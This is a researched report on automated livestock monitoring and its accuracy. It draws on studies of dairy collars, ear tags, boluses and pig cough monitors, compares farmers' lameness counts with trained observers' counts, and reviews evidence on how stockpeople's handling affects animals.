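# Does Automated Monitoring Strengthen or Erode Human Attention to Those Affected? Evidence from Livestock Farming

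## What do monitoring systems on farms do, and whose attention is at stake?

Precision livestock farming (PLF) is the continuous automated monitoring of farm animals with sensors, cameras or microphones. Software turns the data into actions or into alerts, which are messages that an animal or group of animals may need attention. *Association between Prepartum Alerts Generated Using a Commercial Monitoring System*, a study of five UK dairy herds, traces such systems back to the 1990s, when farmers used them to tell which cows were in heat and ready for insemination. Farmers now also use them to detect illness. Software therefore does some of the watching that used to fall entirely to the stockperson, the owner or employee who looks after the animals day to day. Engineers, animal scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the animals benefit and whether the people responsible end up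 noticing more or less. The same questions arise wherever an AI system stands between people and those they are supposed to protect, and dairy farmers have about thirty years of experience with this kind of monitoring.

### One cow, one day

A Holstein cow that calved five days ago on a large dairy in New York State wears a collar that holds a small tag against the left side of her neck. The tag contains a movement sensor and a microphone, which picks up the sounds of rumination, when she brings partly digested feed back up from her first stomach and chews it again. Paudyal (2021), in *Using rumination time to manage health and reproduction in dairy cattle*, puts the normal amount for a healthy adult cow at seven to eight hours a day, most of it at night and during afternoon rest. Pain, hunger and illness all reduce it, so a drop is an early but unspecific sign of trouble. The tag adds up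 her rumination minutes in two-hour blocks, and readers around the barn collect the totals. A meter in the milking parlour records how much milk she gives.

Her rumination time means little by itself. In one study that Paudyal reviews, cows ruminated for an average of 461 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 128 minutes between cows in the same pen but only about 44 minutes for a single cow from one day to the next. Suppose our cow normally ruminates for 560 minutes and today manages 430. She is still close to the herd average, so comparing her only with other cows would miss the drop, which is about three of her own standard deviations. The software therefore also uses her own record. One index that Paudyal describes compares each day's rumination with the same cow's average over the previous seven days, and a second compares it with that of the other cows in the herd.

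A drop in rumination can also be harmless. Cows ruminate less around calving, and in one study of 265 heats they lost an average of 74 minutes a day while in heat. Manufacturers deal with this by combining signals. In one commercial neck tag, described in *Ruminate on this* (Stangaferro, Perez and Giordano, 2019), an algorithm merges rumination and activity each day into a health index from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for ideal patterns and anything under 86 produces an alert. The same Cornell University group added its own rules in later trials, according to Ag Proud's *Automated health monitoring using sensors*. In one trial a cow also got an alert if her rate of milk production fell by more than 15 percent, and in another if her daily yield fell by 20 percent or she ruminated for fewer than 250 minutes. The choice of cut-off changes which cows a person will go and see. The stockperson often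 cannot examine the reasoning behind an alert. The maker of a rival ear tag, which reassesses each cow every 20 minutes, treats the exact workings of its algorithm as intellectual property, according to *Association between Rumination Times Detected by an Ear Tag-Based Accelerometer System*.

Our cow scores 81, and the system sends an alert. At Oakwood Dairy in Auburn, New York, alerts go to the farm's computer and to smartphones, according to the farming magazine Farm Progress (2019). The alert means only that somebody should look at the cow, and it does not identify a disease. This report uses "follow-up check" to mean a person going to an animal because of an alert. For a cow that has just calved, this is usually a clinical examination with a thermometer, a stethoscope and perhaps a urine test.

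Automated monitoring seldom replaces a farmer who knew every cow individually. Ag Proud describes two common routines. On some farms, staff lock all the recently calved cows into headlocks once or twice a day and examine each one, sick or well. On others, someone looks the cows over while they eat or walk to and from the parlour, and picks out the ones that seem unwell. About 80 percent of New York dairies use visual observation to choose which cows to examine. This second routine is unprompted observation, in which a person looks at animals without being sent by an alert, and on a busy farm it can be very quick.

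### Machines that inform and machines that take over

The neck tag is one of many devices. Sani, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Application of precision livestock farming*, sort dairy sensors into those on the cow (collars, ear tags, leg bands), those inside her, and those she walks past or through. Sensors inside the cow include the rumen bolus, a capsule that lies in the first stomach and measures temperature and acidity. Those she walks past or through include milk meters and cameras over a walkway, which can detect the arched back of a lame cow.

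For pigs, the best-known commercial device is a microphone that detects coughing and locates it to a particular pen. Cameras above the pen estimate weight without anyone moving the animals onto a scale. Berckmans (2026), in *Precision livestock farming*, also describes a microphone on a chicken feeder that measures how much a bird has eaten from the sound of its pecking, though a commercial version was still in development in 2025. But poultry systems mostly monitor groups because, as Mason, Wang and Salak-Johnson (2026) point out in *Smart Animal Welfare*, there are too many birds, too close together, for cameras or microphones to follow each one reliably. A dairy cow with a collar has her own record, while a broiler chicken is usually recorded only as part of a flock average, so "attention to the animal" means something different in the two barns.

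All these devices provide information. Sani and colleagues grade sensor systems on four levels: measuring something, interpreting the measurement as a sign of disease or heat, combining it with other information such as costs to give advice, and deciding or acting. Of 151 dairy health systems in research published from 2014 to 2024, about 91 percent were at the second level and none were at the fourth. The review leaves out commercial products not described in journals, so it probably understates what is on sale. Still, in health monitoring, people make the judgements and carry out the treatment.

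Other machines do take over a task. The clearest case is the automatic milking system, a robot that milks cows when they come to it. McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, describe how a sensor on the collar opens the stall if the cow is due for milking. The robot then cleans her teats, locates them with lasers or ultrasound and attaches the cups, and she eats a portion of feed while sensors record the yield and quality of her milk. Automatic feeders for sows and computer-controlled ventilation also take over tasks. The philosopher Werkheiser (2020), in *Technology and responsibility*, distinguishes PLF, which tries to recreate human attention and judgement, from machines like the milking robot, which remove the need for them without trying to recreate them. On a real farm the two are combined, since the milking robot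 also collects dozens of measurements on every cow.

Berckmans, an advocate of PLF, warns about machines that act. Twenty years ago, he writes, equipment companies sent experts to help farmers set their climate controllers. The companies have since cut those staff to save money, and he says nobody now understands the software or spends time on it, so climate control in many animal houses is worse than it was. He expects the same risk with AI controllers. He offers no measurements of the decline, but his account is notable because he supports the technology.

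### Why farms buy them

In 1987, half of all US dairy cows lived in herds of fewer than 80, and by 2017 that midpoint had risen to 1,300, according to McFadden and Raff. Consolidation has continued since then. RFD-TV's *Dairy Report Shows More Milk, Fewer Farms Ahead* gives 23,600 licensed herds for 2025, a thousand fewer than the year before.

Labour is another reason to automate. *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming* (Peña-Lévano, Burney and colleagues, 2025) draws on complete answers from 556 dairy farmers. A third reported substantial difficulty finding skilled workers, and more than half struggled to keep them. Farmers' main motive for robotic milking was to depend less on employees, although only 4.7 percent had robots and about 80 percent did not want them. The labour saving from sensors is clearer. In a trial at Oakwood Dairy, checking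 cows took 711 hours per worker in the group with the usual checks and 284 in the group with sensors. Sensors can also monitor the herd at night, when cows do most of their ruminating and few farms can pay somebody to stand in the barn.

What monitoring does in practice depends on which systems farmers buy. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites a survey of Italian farms in which 48.6 percent had automated heat detection and 0.2 percent had automated monitoring of locomotion problems. Heat detection helps the farmer get cows pregnant, while locomotion monitoring can detect lameness, which hurts the cow. In a more recent Italian survey, *Smart Enough* (2026), farmers put early diagnosis of illness and lameness among the functions they most wanted, so low adoption doesn't show that they don't care. They complained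 of high installation costs and of devices from different makers that do not work together.

### Two opposed expectations

PLF engineers expect continuous monitoring to restore some of the attention that animals lost as farms grew. Berckmans argues that farmers once kept few animals and spent much of the day among them, but that farms with tens of thousands "cannot rely on manual observation". He insists on calling the technology a "tool" because it is meant to support stockpeople and vets, not replace them. In his example, researchers ran a cough monitor on a pig farm but withheld its alerts from the farmer. The farmer took ten days to treat the first infection, treated the second five days after the monitor had detected it, and missed the third. This is one group of pigs, chosen by a proponent of the technology, but it shows the kind of failure he has in mind.

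Some supporters of the technology are less modest about it than he is. The economists McFadden and Raff list among its benefits that it can "supplant the need for operators to observe in person each cow", which is close to what the critics fear.

Tuyttens and colleagues, who work on animal welfare and sensor technology, set out the critics' case as twelve threats in four groups:

- **Direct harm to the animals:** (1) technical failures; (2) harm from wearing the hardware, being exposed to it or having to adapt to it; (3) wrong predictions, because developers have not tested the system properly under real farm conditions; (4) a focus on what is easy to measure over what matters most for welfare.
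- **Harm by way of the caretaker:** (5) too much or too little reliance on the system; (6) less time, or less good time, with the animals; (7) loss of animal-oriented skills.
- **Harm by way of changes in farming:** (8) housing and management that suit the technology at the animals' expense; (9) more industrial farming.
- **Harm by way of the animals' moral status:** (10) more unequal concern for different species; (11) a stronger tendency to see animals as instruments; (12) more consumption of animal products.

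Threats 5 to 7 concern attention. Over-reliance means trusting a system so much that its errors and omissions go unnoticed. Tuyttens and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of this, and farmers more often seem to trust the systems too little. They also argue that the hours a machine saves will probably go into keeping more animals or employing fewer staff. The contact that remains may be unpleasant for the animals, since milking and feeding are easier to automate than vaccinating. Skill loss means that people get worse at spotting problems unaided, or never learn to, because a system does it for them. Tuyttens and colleagues present all of these as possibilities. They also say that the welfare benefits claimed for PLF lack hard evidence, so in 2022 there was little data on either the benefits or the threats.

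Much of the dispute is about what to compare monitored barns with. Berckmans compares a monitored barn of thousands with an unmonitored barn of the same size, and in that comparison it is hard to object to more data. Tuyttens and colleagues doubt that the size of the barn is fixed, because the technology itself makes larger herds manageable. The herd manager at Oakwood gave some support to both views, telling Farm Progress that the sensors left more time to care for cows with special needs and check the herd for lameness, but also let the farm add 300 cows without necessarily hiring anyone.

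Werkheiser's objection would apply even if the sensors worked perfectly. He allows that an algorithm may sometimes do better than an attentive farmer on a small farm. But he argues that we don't usually think a person with a duty to care for a child or an elderly parent can meet it by having technology do the caring, because the engineers may not know which signs a carer learns to look for, and because the duty may include having a relationship with the person cared for. He admits that a large feeding operation probably cannot meet such a duty anyway. PLF would then be a poor substitute in a bad situation, and would not fix it.

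### Four things called attention

The two sides often use one word for different things. It helps to separate four.

*Detecting a problem* means that a person notices it or a system displays it on a screen. *Acting on it* means going to the animal and doing what is needed. *Being present* means spending time among the animals, whether or not anything is wrong. *Being able to notice unaided* is the skill a stockperson would rely on if the system failed or was not built to catch the problem.

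Detection, response and direct contact can change in different directions on the same farm. A collar may improve detection by flagging a sick cow at three in the morning, but the cow is hardly better off if nobody checks the phone until noon. A milking robot adds measurements but removes the two or three daily occasions on which a person had a reason to stand next to each cow. This leaves mediated contact, in which people know the animals mainly through what a system reports. Who knows the animals may also change. A 2026 industry survey, reported in Dairy Herd Management's *Data Fatigue*, found that 90 percent of US dairy operators use measuring tools, while most leave the analysis to consultants, nutritionists and vets, some of whom will rarely see the cows.

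The last three do not have to fall when the first one rises, either. The Oakwood manager thought his staff were trying to outsmart the system by finding sick cows before the alert came, which would keep them in practice at spotting illness by eye.

Berckmans's case is mostly about detection. In the list by Tuyttens and colleagues, threat 5 concerns detection and action, threat 6 concerns presence, and threat 7 concerns unaided noticing. A trial showing that collars find sick cows sooner is therefore good evidence for his case but almost no evidence about threats 6 and 7. Unaided noticing is the hardest of the four to study, because a farm can lose it without any change in its records as long as the sensors keep working.

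## How well do stockpeople notice trouble unaided, and what is their attention worth to the animals?

Lameness is the easiest problem to use for studying how well stockpeople notice trouble unaided. A lame cow limps visibly, usually because her foot hurts, and a trained observer can check a stockperson's count of lame cows by counting the same herd on the same day. The observer's count is seldom close to the stockperson's.

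### Farmers' counts and observers' counts

Leach, Whay and colleagues (2010), in *Working towards a reduction in cattle lameness*, asked the farmer or a member of staff on each of 222 dairy farms in England and Wales how many cows in the milking herd were lame that day. A researcher then watched the cows leave the milking parlour and scored each one from 0 to 3. Cows counted as lame if they scored 2 (a definite limp or an arched spine) or 3 (unable to keep up with a brisk human walk and obviously in pain). On average, the farmers estimated that 6.9 percent of the herd was lame, while the researchers found 36 percent. Only three farmers gave a higher figure than the researcher.

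Jensen, Oehm and colleagues (2022), in *German Farmers' Awareness of Lameness in Their Dairy Herds*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Veterinarians scored 84,998 cows in 751 herds, and the farmers estimated how many of their cows were lame or "did not walk sound", a description broad enough to include mild cases. The table compares the English and Welsh averages with the German ones and with those that Jensen and colleagues collected from other recent surveys.

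| Where | Farms | Lame, according to trained observers | Lame, according to farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 222 | 36% | 6.9% |
| Germany | 751 | 29.7% | 11.6% |
| Canada, various housing | 237 | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Canada, cows tied in stalls | 93 | 36.9% | 25.3% |
| Australia, pasture | 63 | 19.1% | 5% |
| Australia, pasture | 50 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Brazil, pasture | 44 | 14.4% (severe cases only) | 6.5% |

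The scoring scales differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In every row, though, the farmers' figure is lower than the observers', and in all but one it is less than half.

In the median German herd, the farmer counted 43 percent as many lame cows as the veterinarians did in the north, 24 percent in the east and 30 percent in the south. Some of the cows farmers counted may not have been lame, so the share of lame cows they knew about could be lower still. Fifty-eight farmers said they had no lame cows. Twenty of them were right, but twelve others had herds in which at least a quarter of the cows were lame. The farmers do not seem to have been hiding lameness, since most reacted with concern or shock when the veterinarians gave them the list of lame cows at the end of the visit.

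The observers' scores are not fully reliable either. When the German veterinarians scored the same cows, their agreement was between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the gap between farmers' and observers' estimates must therefore come from the difficulty of judging a limp. But that difficulty would make farmers overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and only 62 of the German farmers overestimated.

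### Why people miss what is in front of them

One explanation for the farmers' low estimates is that they often keep the word "lame" for severe cases, as Sadiq, Ramanoon and colleagues (2019) conclude from the literature in *Dairy Farmers' Perceptions of and Actions in Relation to Lameness Management*. The English and Welsh numbers seem to fit, because the farmers' average of 6.9 percent is close to the 5.4 percent that the researchers scored as severely lame. The explanation fits individual farms less well. On 68 farms the farmer's figure was lower than the researchers' figure for severe cases, and in Germany the farmers' estimates tracked severe lameness only slightly better than lameness in general.

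*Lameness in Beef Cattle* reports a small study of British beef farms that tested whether farmers underestimate lameness mainly because they use the word differently from researchers. Farmers' first estimates, made in their own terms, averaged 7 percentage points below the researcher's. After the researchers explained their scoring system, the farmers' estimates were still 6 points below. If vocabulary were the main problem, the explanation should have closed most of the gap.

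People in the industry also say that cattle hide illness. Bovine Veterinarian's *Take the guesswork out of dairy management* claims that many cows instinctively hide problems because they are herd animals, but the article promotes a sensor system and offers no evidence. Cows may hide an infection or a digestive upset, but this cannot explain much about lameness, since the researchers found the lame cows just by watching them walk.

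Unlike the researchers, most farmers looked for lame cows while doing other work. Of the 720 German farmers whose method Jensen and colleagues tabulate, 659 did this and only 32 made it a separate job. Leach and colleagues think this matters, and point to earlier work in which farmers and researchers scored the same cows at the same time and agreed more closely. A study of sheep farmers also hints that attention matters. In *Assessment of farmer recognition and reporting of lameness in adults*, King and Green asked farmers with 35 English flocks about one particular group of sheep, which a researcher inspected the same day. All the farmers could recognise a lame sheep, and they under-reported lameness only slightly. Being able to recognise lameness is different from habitually looking for it, and the habit seems to be what many dairy farms lack. However, the 32 German farmers who made lameness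 a separate job did not count significantly more of their lame cows, though with so few farms, split over three regions, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

A common condition can also come to look normal. Leach and colleagues suggest that a farmer surrounded by lame cows may forget how a sound one walks. Nobody in these studies tested that, but some of the German answers fit it. In all three regions, farmers who were completely satisfied with their herd's health had the lowest counts relative to the veterinarians', at 24, 5 and 16 percent. This result needs caution because none of the three differences met the stricter threshold (p below 0.0024) that Jensen and colleagues set to allow for running 21 comparisons in each region, although the one in the east came close at 0.0027.

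German farmers who said they had an emotional relationship with their cows also noticed no more lameness than those who said they did not.

The common claim that people notice less because farms have grown has limited and mixed support. Leach and colleagues found that farmers underestimated by more in larger herds and where each worker had more cows, but both correlations were weak (0.27 and 0.15). In Germany, Jensen and colleagues found a weak link with herd size in the south, where herds are small, and none elsewhere.

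Animals also need prompt treatment once someone notices trouble. In one study that Sadiq and colleagues review, staff identified and treated 75 percent of the cows with high lameness scores, but only 35 percent of those treatments came within three weeks of the first sign. Farmers in England and Wales most often blamed a lack of time and labour. Money also affects which problems farmers focus on. Of the farmers there who ranked their efforts, 42 percent put the most effort into mastitis, an udder infection that quickly affects the price of milk, and 19 percent put the most into lameness. The lameness specialist Owen Atkinson told Farmers Weekly, in *Why farmers are failing to spot lameness in dairy herds*, that the cost of lameness is hard to see because lame cows still produce milk. *Assessment of the welfare of dairy cattle* (2003), a study of 53 English dairy farms, shows a similar imbalance.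 More than three quarters of a panel of 50 experts thought that 32 of the farms had to act on mastitis and at least 42 on lameness.

People can do much better with organised checks. *Effects of Increased Vigilance for Locomotion Disorders on Lameness and Production* summarises a later trial by Leach's group in which people scored the cows' walking every 14 days and treated lame ones within 48 hours. Cows were treated far sooner and fewer were lame. The trial combined earlier detection with quicker treatment, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checks alone, but it needed no sensors. A sensor that outperforms ordinary practice may therefore not outperform people doing organised checks.

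### Fourteen seconds for a fresh cow

Illness around calving has not been surveyed the way lameness has, with an outsider re-examining the whole herd, but there is better information on how people look for it. Cows are most likely to fall ill in the weeks after calving, when farmers call them fresh cows. About 80 percent of New York dairies choose cows for examination by eye, and they often do it around milking, when there is less time to observe properly, according to an Ag Proud article by Giordano, the Cornell scientist behind the sensor trials. Farm Progress reported that in a survey of 60 dairies by Giordano's group, most checked their fresh cows once a day and 36 percent did so twice. Five percent did not monitor them at all because they lacked labour, time or trained people.

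In *Fresh cow evaluations and treatments on California dairies*, Espadamala, Pallares and colleagues timed these evaluations on 19 farms with between 600 and 9,500 cows. The median was 13.8 seconds per cow, including treatments, and farms ranged from 1.5 to 45 seconds. All 19 looked for abnormal vaginal discharge, a retained placenta and cows that could not stand, and two looked for nothing else. Only seven considered appetite, and nine checked temperature. A cow with a poor appetite but no discharge would have had a fair chance of attention on some of these farms and almost none on others.

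König, Hancock and colleagues (2023) note in *Systematic Evaluation of Different Fresh Cow Monitoring Procedures* that more thorough examinations keep cows from eating and lying down, and that farmers are reluctant to adopt them partly because they take so long. On smaller farms, stockpeople do much of their watching during other work. In *Transition cow management in 27 spring-calving, pasture-based dairy herds*, a study from the south of Ireland, 17 of 26 farmers monitored their cows' health mainly during milking. Eight used activity or rumination monitors, and two did no systematic monitoring.

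In beef feedlots, staff ride or walk through pens looking for cattle with respiratory disease. Timsit, Dendukuri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical illness for bovine respiratory disease (BRD) diagnosis*, pooled studies that compared these judgements with lung damage at slaughter. They estimated that staff pick out 27 percent of sick animals (the sensitivity) and leave alone 92 percent of healthy ones (the specificity). In a pen of 100 cattle with 20 sick, staff would find about five of the sick ones, miss fifteen and pull out six healthy ones. The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1 to 96 percent for a future study, so it is a poor guide to how any particular crew performs. White, in *Monitoring systems for identifying bovine respiratory disease*, attributes poor detection to the short time observers have and to signs of illness that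 are subjective and vary from case to case.

### What a person does to an animal by being there

Judging by these figures, stockpeople seem to be poor at noticing trouble unaided. But their presence in the barn also affects the animals directly, for better or worse, and much research since the 1980s has tried to establish how.

The standard account of how stockpeople affect their animals comes from the Australian researchers Paul Hemsworth and Grahame Coleman. *The human−animal relationship in dairy animals* (Napolitano, Bragaglio and colleagues, 2020) explains that a stockperson's attitude to the animals shapes how he or she handles them. Slaps, shouts and sudden movement make the animals afraid of people, while patting, quiet talk and slow movement make them less so. Fear is stressful, and stress lowers both welfare and production. Researchers call the resulting closeness or distance between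 animals and their keepers the human-animal relationship, and they often measure it by how near a cow lets a stranger come before she steps away.

Fear lowers milk yield in dairy cows partly because a frightened cow lets her milk down less completely, leaving more of it in the udder. She also steps and kicks during milking. Napolitano and colleagues cite studies in which cows on farms with rougher handling kicked more and had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their milk. In dairy buffaloes, rougher handling was associated with more injections of oxytocin, the hormone that triggers milk letdown, which staff gave to animals that were holding back their milk.

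Much of this evidence compares farms. *Current strategies for reproductive management of gilts and sows in North America* reports that, across 19 Australian pig farms, those where sows were more afraid of people had worse reproductive results, and the stockperson's behaviour correlated with both. *The Animal-Human Interface in Farm Animal Production* lists similar links between fear and milk yield in cows, egg production in hens, and stillbirths in sows. These correlations don't show what causes what. A third factor, such as poor management, may lead to both rough handling and poor yields, and nervous cows that balk make impatient workers rougher.

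Experiments avoid that problem by assigning animals to different kinds of handling. In one that Napolitano and colleagues describe, rough handling of pregnant goats raised the cortisol in their saliva and caused more pregnancy losses, while gentle handling led to better mothering. In another, lactating goats that people stroked gained chest girth, a rough measure of body weight, but unhandled goats did not. The second result is more relevant to automation because it compares gentle contact with no contact rather than with abuse.

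Stockpeople's attitudes and behaviour are less closely linked to animals' fear and production where people hardly touch the animals. *Review of human-animal interactions and their impact on animal productivity and welfare* describes a study of 24 commercial broiler farms that found no relationship between stockpeople's attitudes and their behaviour, and weaker links between behaviour, fear and production than in pigs or cows. The researchers attributed this to the lack of physical contact and the large number of birds per person.

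### Training the people

If the chain is causal, changing stockpeople's attitudes and behaviour should also affect the animals. Hemsworth, Coleman and their colleagues tested this on commercial farms by training stockpeople to change both their beliefs about the animals and their handling. They began with pigs in the 1990s, and the trained staff became gentler and the pigs less fearful. Their dairy trial followed in 2002, and Napolitano and colleagues report that it improved the stockpeople's attitudes and behaviour and reduced the cows' fear of people.

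The cows' response is the most convincing part of the evidence, because cows don't know which farms are in the trained group. Stockpeople may behave better when they know a researcher is watching, and people filling in a questionnaire may guess what the researcher wants to hear.

Replication is patchy. Training has also improved the attitudes and behaviour of people who work with beef cattle, but for dairy cows Napolitano and colleagues cite only the Australian trial, and they list no studies linking attitudes to behaviour among people who keep buffaloes or goats. The trials also test less than the debate about monitoring needs, because they changed how people treated the animals and did not set out to change how many hours people spent with them. They are therefore good evidence that the quality of contact matters, but only indirect evidence about its quantity.

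Napolitano and colleagues suggest that precision livestock farming (PLF) could also help assess stockpeople. Sensors could record how animals react to handling, and so show which of each stockperson's habits need correcting.

### What would go if contact fell

If a farm automates milking and health checks and people spend half as much time among the cows, the evidence from farms without automation suggests that the cows could lose some of the benefits of human attention. A later section covers studies of whether cows on automated farms grow more fearful of people.

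Casual noticing would suffer, since most farmers in Ireland and Germany notice problems while doing other work. For lameness the loss would be limited, because farmers found perhaps a third of cases this way. It would still matter, because that third probably includes many of the worst cases. Jensen and colleagues also found no German farmer using an automatic system that could have detected them instead.

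On a farm with rough staff, less contact might well be better for the animals. Napolitano and colleagues describe a comparison of buffalo milking parlours in which staff treated the animals worse where they handled them one by one than where they moved them in groups. They suggest that individual handling gave staff more opportunities to treat the animals badly.

Good contact is harder to replace, because on most farms it happens during milking, feeding and moving animals. A farm that automates those jobs would have to schedule it separately. Scheduled contact can work. In another buffalo study, heifers that got used to the milking routine and to two milkers before their first calving kicked and stepped less once regular milking began.

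## How accurate are the alerts, and which harms do they miss?

If people spend less time among their animals, it matters more whether alerts identify the right ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of animals with a problem that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of animals without a problem that it leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged animals that do have a problem, so it determines how often a stockperson who responds to an alert finds a sick animal.

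Measuring sensitivity requires examining the unflagged animals as well as the flagged ones, or the missed cases won't be counted. Few field tests have done this.

### An ear tag on a German dairy

One trial that did so ran between 2020 and 2021 on a dairy farm in northern Germany with about 1,900 Holsteins. Veterinarians there tested an ear tag that triggers an alert when a cow's rumination drops sharply within 24 hours or declines over several days. They randomly assigned 396 cows to two groups at calving. In the conventional group of 199 cows, they checked every cow daily for ten days without seeing her alerts. In the sensor group of 197, they examined a cow only if the tag flagged her, but did so more thoroughly than in the daily checks. The tag's maker helped fund the trial and employed four of its nine authors, so a bias against the product is unlikely.

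In the conventional group, the vets found a disorder in 49 cows, and the alerts had a sensitivity of 71 percent and a specificity of 47 percent. These figures could not be calculated for the sensor group because the vets there examined only cows with alerts, so all 50 cows they diagnosed had one. Likewise, a farm that checks only flagged cows cannot tell how many sick cows the tag misses, because every sick cow it finds will have had an alert.

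The vets got round this for two disorders by testing the blood of every cow in the sensor group on set days. The tag had flagged 71 percent of the cows with ketosis and 75 percent of those with low blood calcium. In ketosis, a cow short of energy breaks down too much body fat. Specificity was again below 50 percent for both disorders. Most of the ketosis was mild, so a person might well have missed it too.

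In a group of 100 cows that have just calved, 30 of them ill (slightly more than in the trial), the tag's sensitivity of 71 percent means it would flag 21 of the ill cows and miss 9. With a specificity of 47 percent, it would also flag 37 of the 70 healthy cows. The stockperson would therefore have 58 cows to visit, of which 21 (36 percent) would be ill. Of the 42 cows without an alert, 9 (21 percent) would be ill.

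The stockperson learns little from either result. Without any data, each cow has a 30 percent chance of being ill. An alert raises that to 36 percent, and the lack of one lowers it to 21 percent. Choosing 58 cows at random would find about 17 of the 30 ill ones, compared with 21 for the tag.

If only 5 of the 100 cows are ill and the tag is as accurate as before, it flags three or four of them, along with about 50 of the 95 healthy ones. Fewer than 7 percent of the flagged cows are ill, so the stockperson visits about fifteen cows for each sick one. Only 3 percent of the unflagged cows are ill, a lower share than before. Healthy cows now outnumber ill ones by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them would produce more false alerts than true ones.

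### Why the tag did so poorly

Most of the false alerts in the trial were clearly due to calving, which disrupts rumination in healthy cows too. Of all the alerts, 87 percent were active on the day after calving. Cows that never had an alert ruminated for 583 minutes on the day before calving and 373 on the day of calving. On the following day, flagged cows with a disorder averaged 387 minutes and flagged cows without one averaged 437. Individual cows in both groups varied by more than 100 minutes around those averages, so a 50-minute gap does little to show which flagged cows have a disorder. The tag would probably do better later in lactation, when calving no longer interferes, but cows are most likely to fall ill in the weeks around calving.

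The same data can also yield a much higher specificity. Earlier studies counted each day of each cow's life as a separate case, over 60 to 80 days, so every uneventful day without an alert counted as a success. If the vets had used this method, their specificity would have been 85 or 86 percent instead of 47. Daily specificity also has to be very high to keep false alerts manageable. An early Cornell validation of a neck tag found a daily specificity of 98 percent, which still means 20 false alerts a day in a herd of 1,000 healthy cows.

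The vets diagnosed similar numbers of cows in the two groups (49 and 50), but the illnesses they found differed. They recorded fever of unknown cause in 17 conventional cows and 6 sensor cows, and a poorly working rumen (the first stomach) in 4 conventional cows and 29 sensor cows. The cows were assigned to groups at random, so the true rates of illness were presumably similar. But the vets took the temperature of every conventional cow every day, and listened to the rumen only in flagged sensor cows. Fever alone may not reduce rumination enough to cause an alert. If fever was equally common in both groups, about ten sensor cows had a fever that nobody found.

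### Other animals, other alerts

More recently, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, followed up 102 alerts for a single disease, mastitis, on nine German dairy farms in 2025. A bolus in the cow's stomach measures temperature and movement, and the manufacturer does not disclose how its software combines them. After each alert, farm staff examined the cow and took milk samples, and the researchers checked back with them four days later.

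In 40 of the 102 cases (a positive predictive value of 39 percent), the cow had clinical mastitis, meaning visible changes in the milk or udder, either on the day of sampling or within those four days. Pries and colleagues had expected about 80 percent, and they extended the study when early results were lower. Results varied widely between farms. On one, all 9 alerts were followed by mastitis, and on two others none of 11 were.

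The 39 percent figure may understate the alerts' accuracy. Farmers gave painkillers, antibiotics or both to 39 of the 62 cows that did not develop mastitis, and early treatment may have prevented some cases. Even if it prevented mastitis in all 39, the other 23 stayed free of visible mastitis without it, so the true figure can't be above 77 percent. Some alerts may also have reflected infections without visible signs, which the study did not investigate. The figure could also be too high, because the manufacturer supplied the contacts for eight of the nine farms, which may not be typical of its customers. Seven of the cows without mastitis received antibiotics, and the European Union wants to halve sales of these drugs for farmed animals by 2030.

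The study could not measure sensitivity because nobody examined the unflagged cows daily. The system may miss milder cases, since mild and moderate mastitis usually changes only the udder and milk, while severe mastitis brings fever. Severe cases also made up a larger share of the 40 cases than expected from an earlier German study. Detecting severe cases is useful, and in five of the eight severe cases the alert came before the farmer could diagnose the disease. But seven of the nine farms relied mainly on the alerts to detect mastitis.

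The worst result comes from a study on pasture. McCarthy, Underdahl and colleagues (2023) put ear tags on 60 young beef heifers grazing 70 hectares in North Dakota, as reported in *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects of mineral and protein supplements*. Over 57 days, the tags issued 146 health alerts for 34 of the heifers, three of which needed treatment. Staff treated nine others that had no alert. All twelve treated heifers had foot rot, an infection that makes cattle lame.

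Those counts give a sensitivity of 25 percent, a specificity of 35 percent and a positive predictive value of 9 percent. Heifers without an alert were more likely to need treatment (9 of 26) than heifers with one (3 of 34). This may be partly chance, since there were only twelve sick animals in a single herd, and staff may have overlooked mild illness in the flagged heifers. Heat alerts did little better, since the system reported signs of heat in 16 of 28 heifers that an ultrasound scan had shown to be pregnant.

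The same brand of tag did better on five UK dairy herds in *Association between Prepartum Alerts Generated Using a Commercial Monitoring System*, which tested whether alerts before calving predict which cows will need treatment in the three weeks after. Of 986 cows, 382 had an alert and 312 later needed treatment; 162 were in both groups. The paper mislabels some of its accuracy figures, so the table gives values calculated from its counts.

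| Test | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumination alerts after calving, one German dairy | Daily checks by vets, 199 cows | 71% | 47% | about 30% |
| Alerts before calving, five UK herds (*Association between Prepartum Alerts Generated Using a Commercial Monitoring System*) | Farm treatment records, 986 cows | 52% | 67% | 42% |
| Health alerts on pasture (McCarthy and colleagues) | Staff treatment logs, 60 heifers | 25% | 35% | 9% |
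| Mastitis alerts, nine German farms (Pries and colleagues) | Farm staff's examinations, 102 alerts | unknown | unknown | 39% |

After calving, the UK farms found sick cows using health alerts from the same tags and a quick look each day. A cow that the tags missed both before and after calving could easily have gone untreated, and would then be counted as healthy in the UK figures.

Comparing the table with the previous section's figures for feedlot staff is risky because they cover different diseases in different cattle. The ear tag on the German dairy detected 71 percent of the sick animals, against 27 percent for the feedlot staff, but it also disturbed far more of the healthy ones.

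### Validation, and what it validates

Software often performs worse on new farms than on those where its developers trained it. Tuyttens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a student project that taught a program to tell wolves from huskies. The program seemed accurate until its users found that it had learned to recognise snow, which was in the background of nearly all the wolf pictures. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that their tags have a similar problem, and want developers to train the software on beef cattle at pasture.

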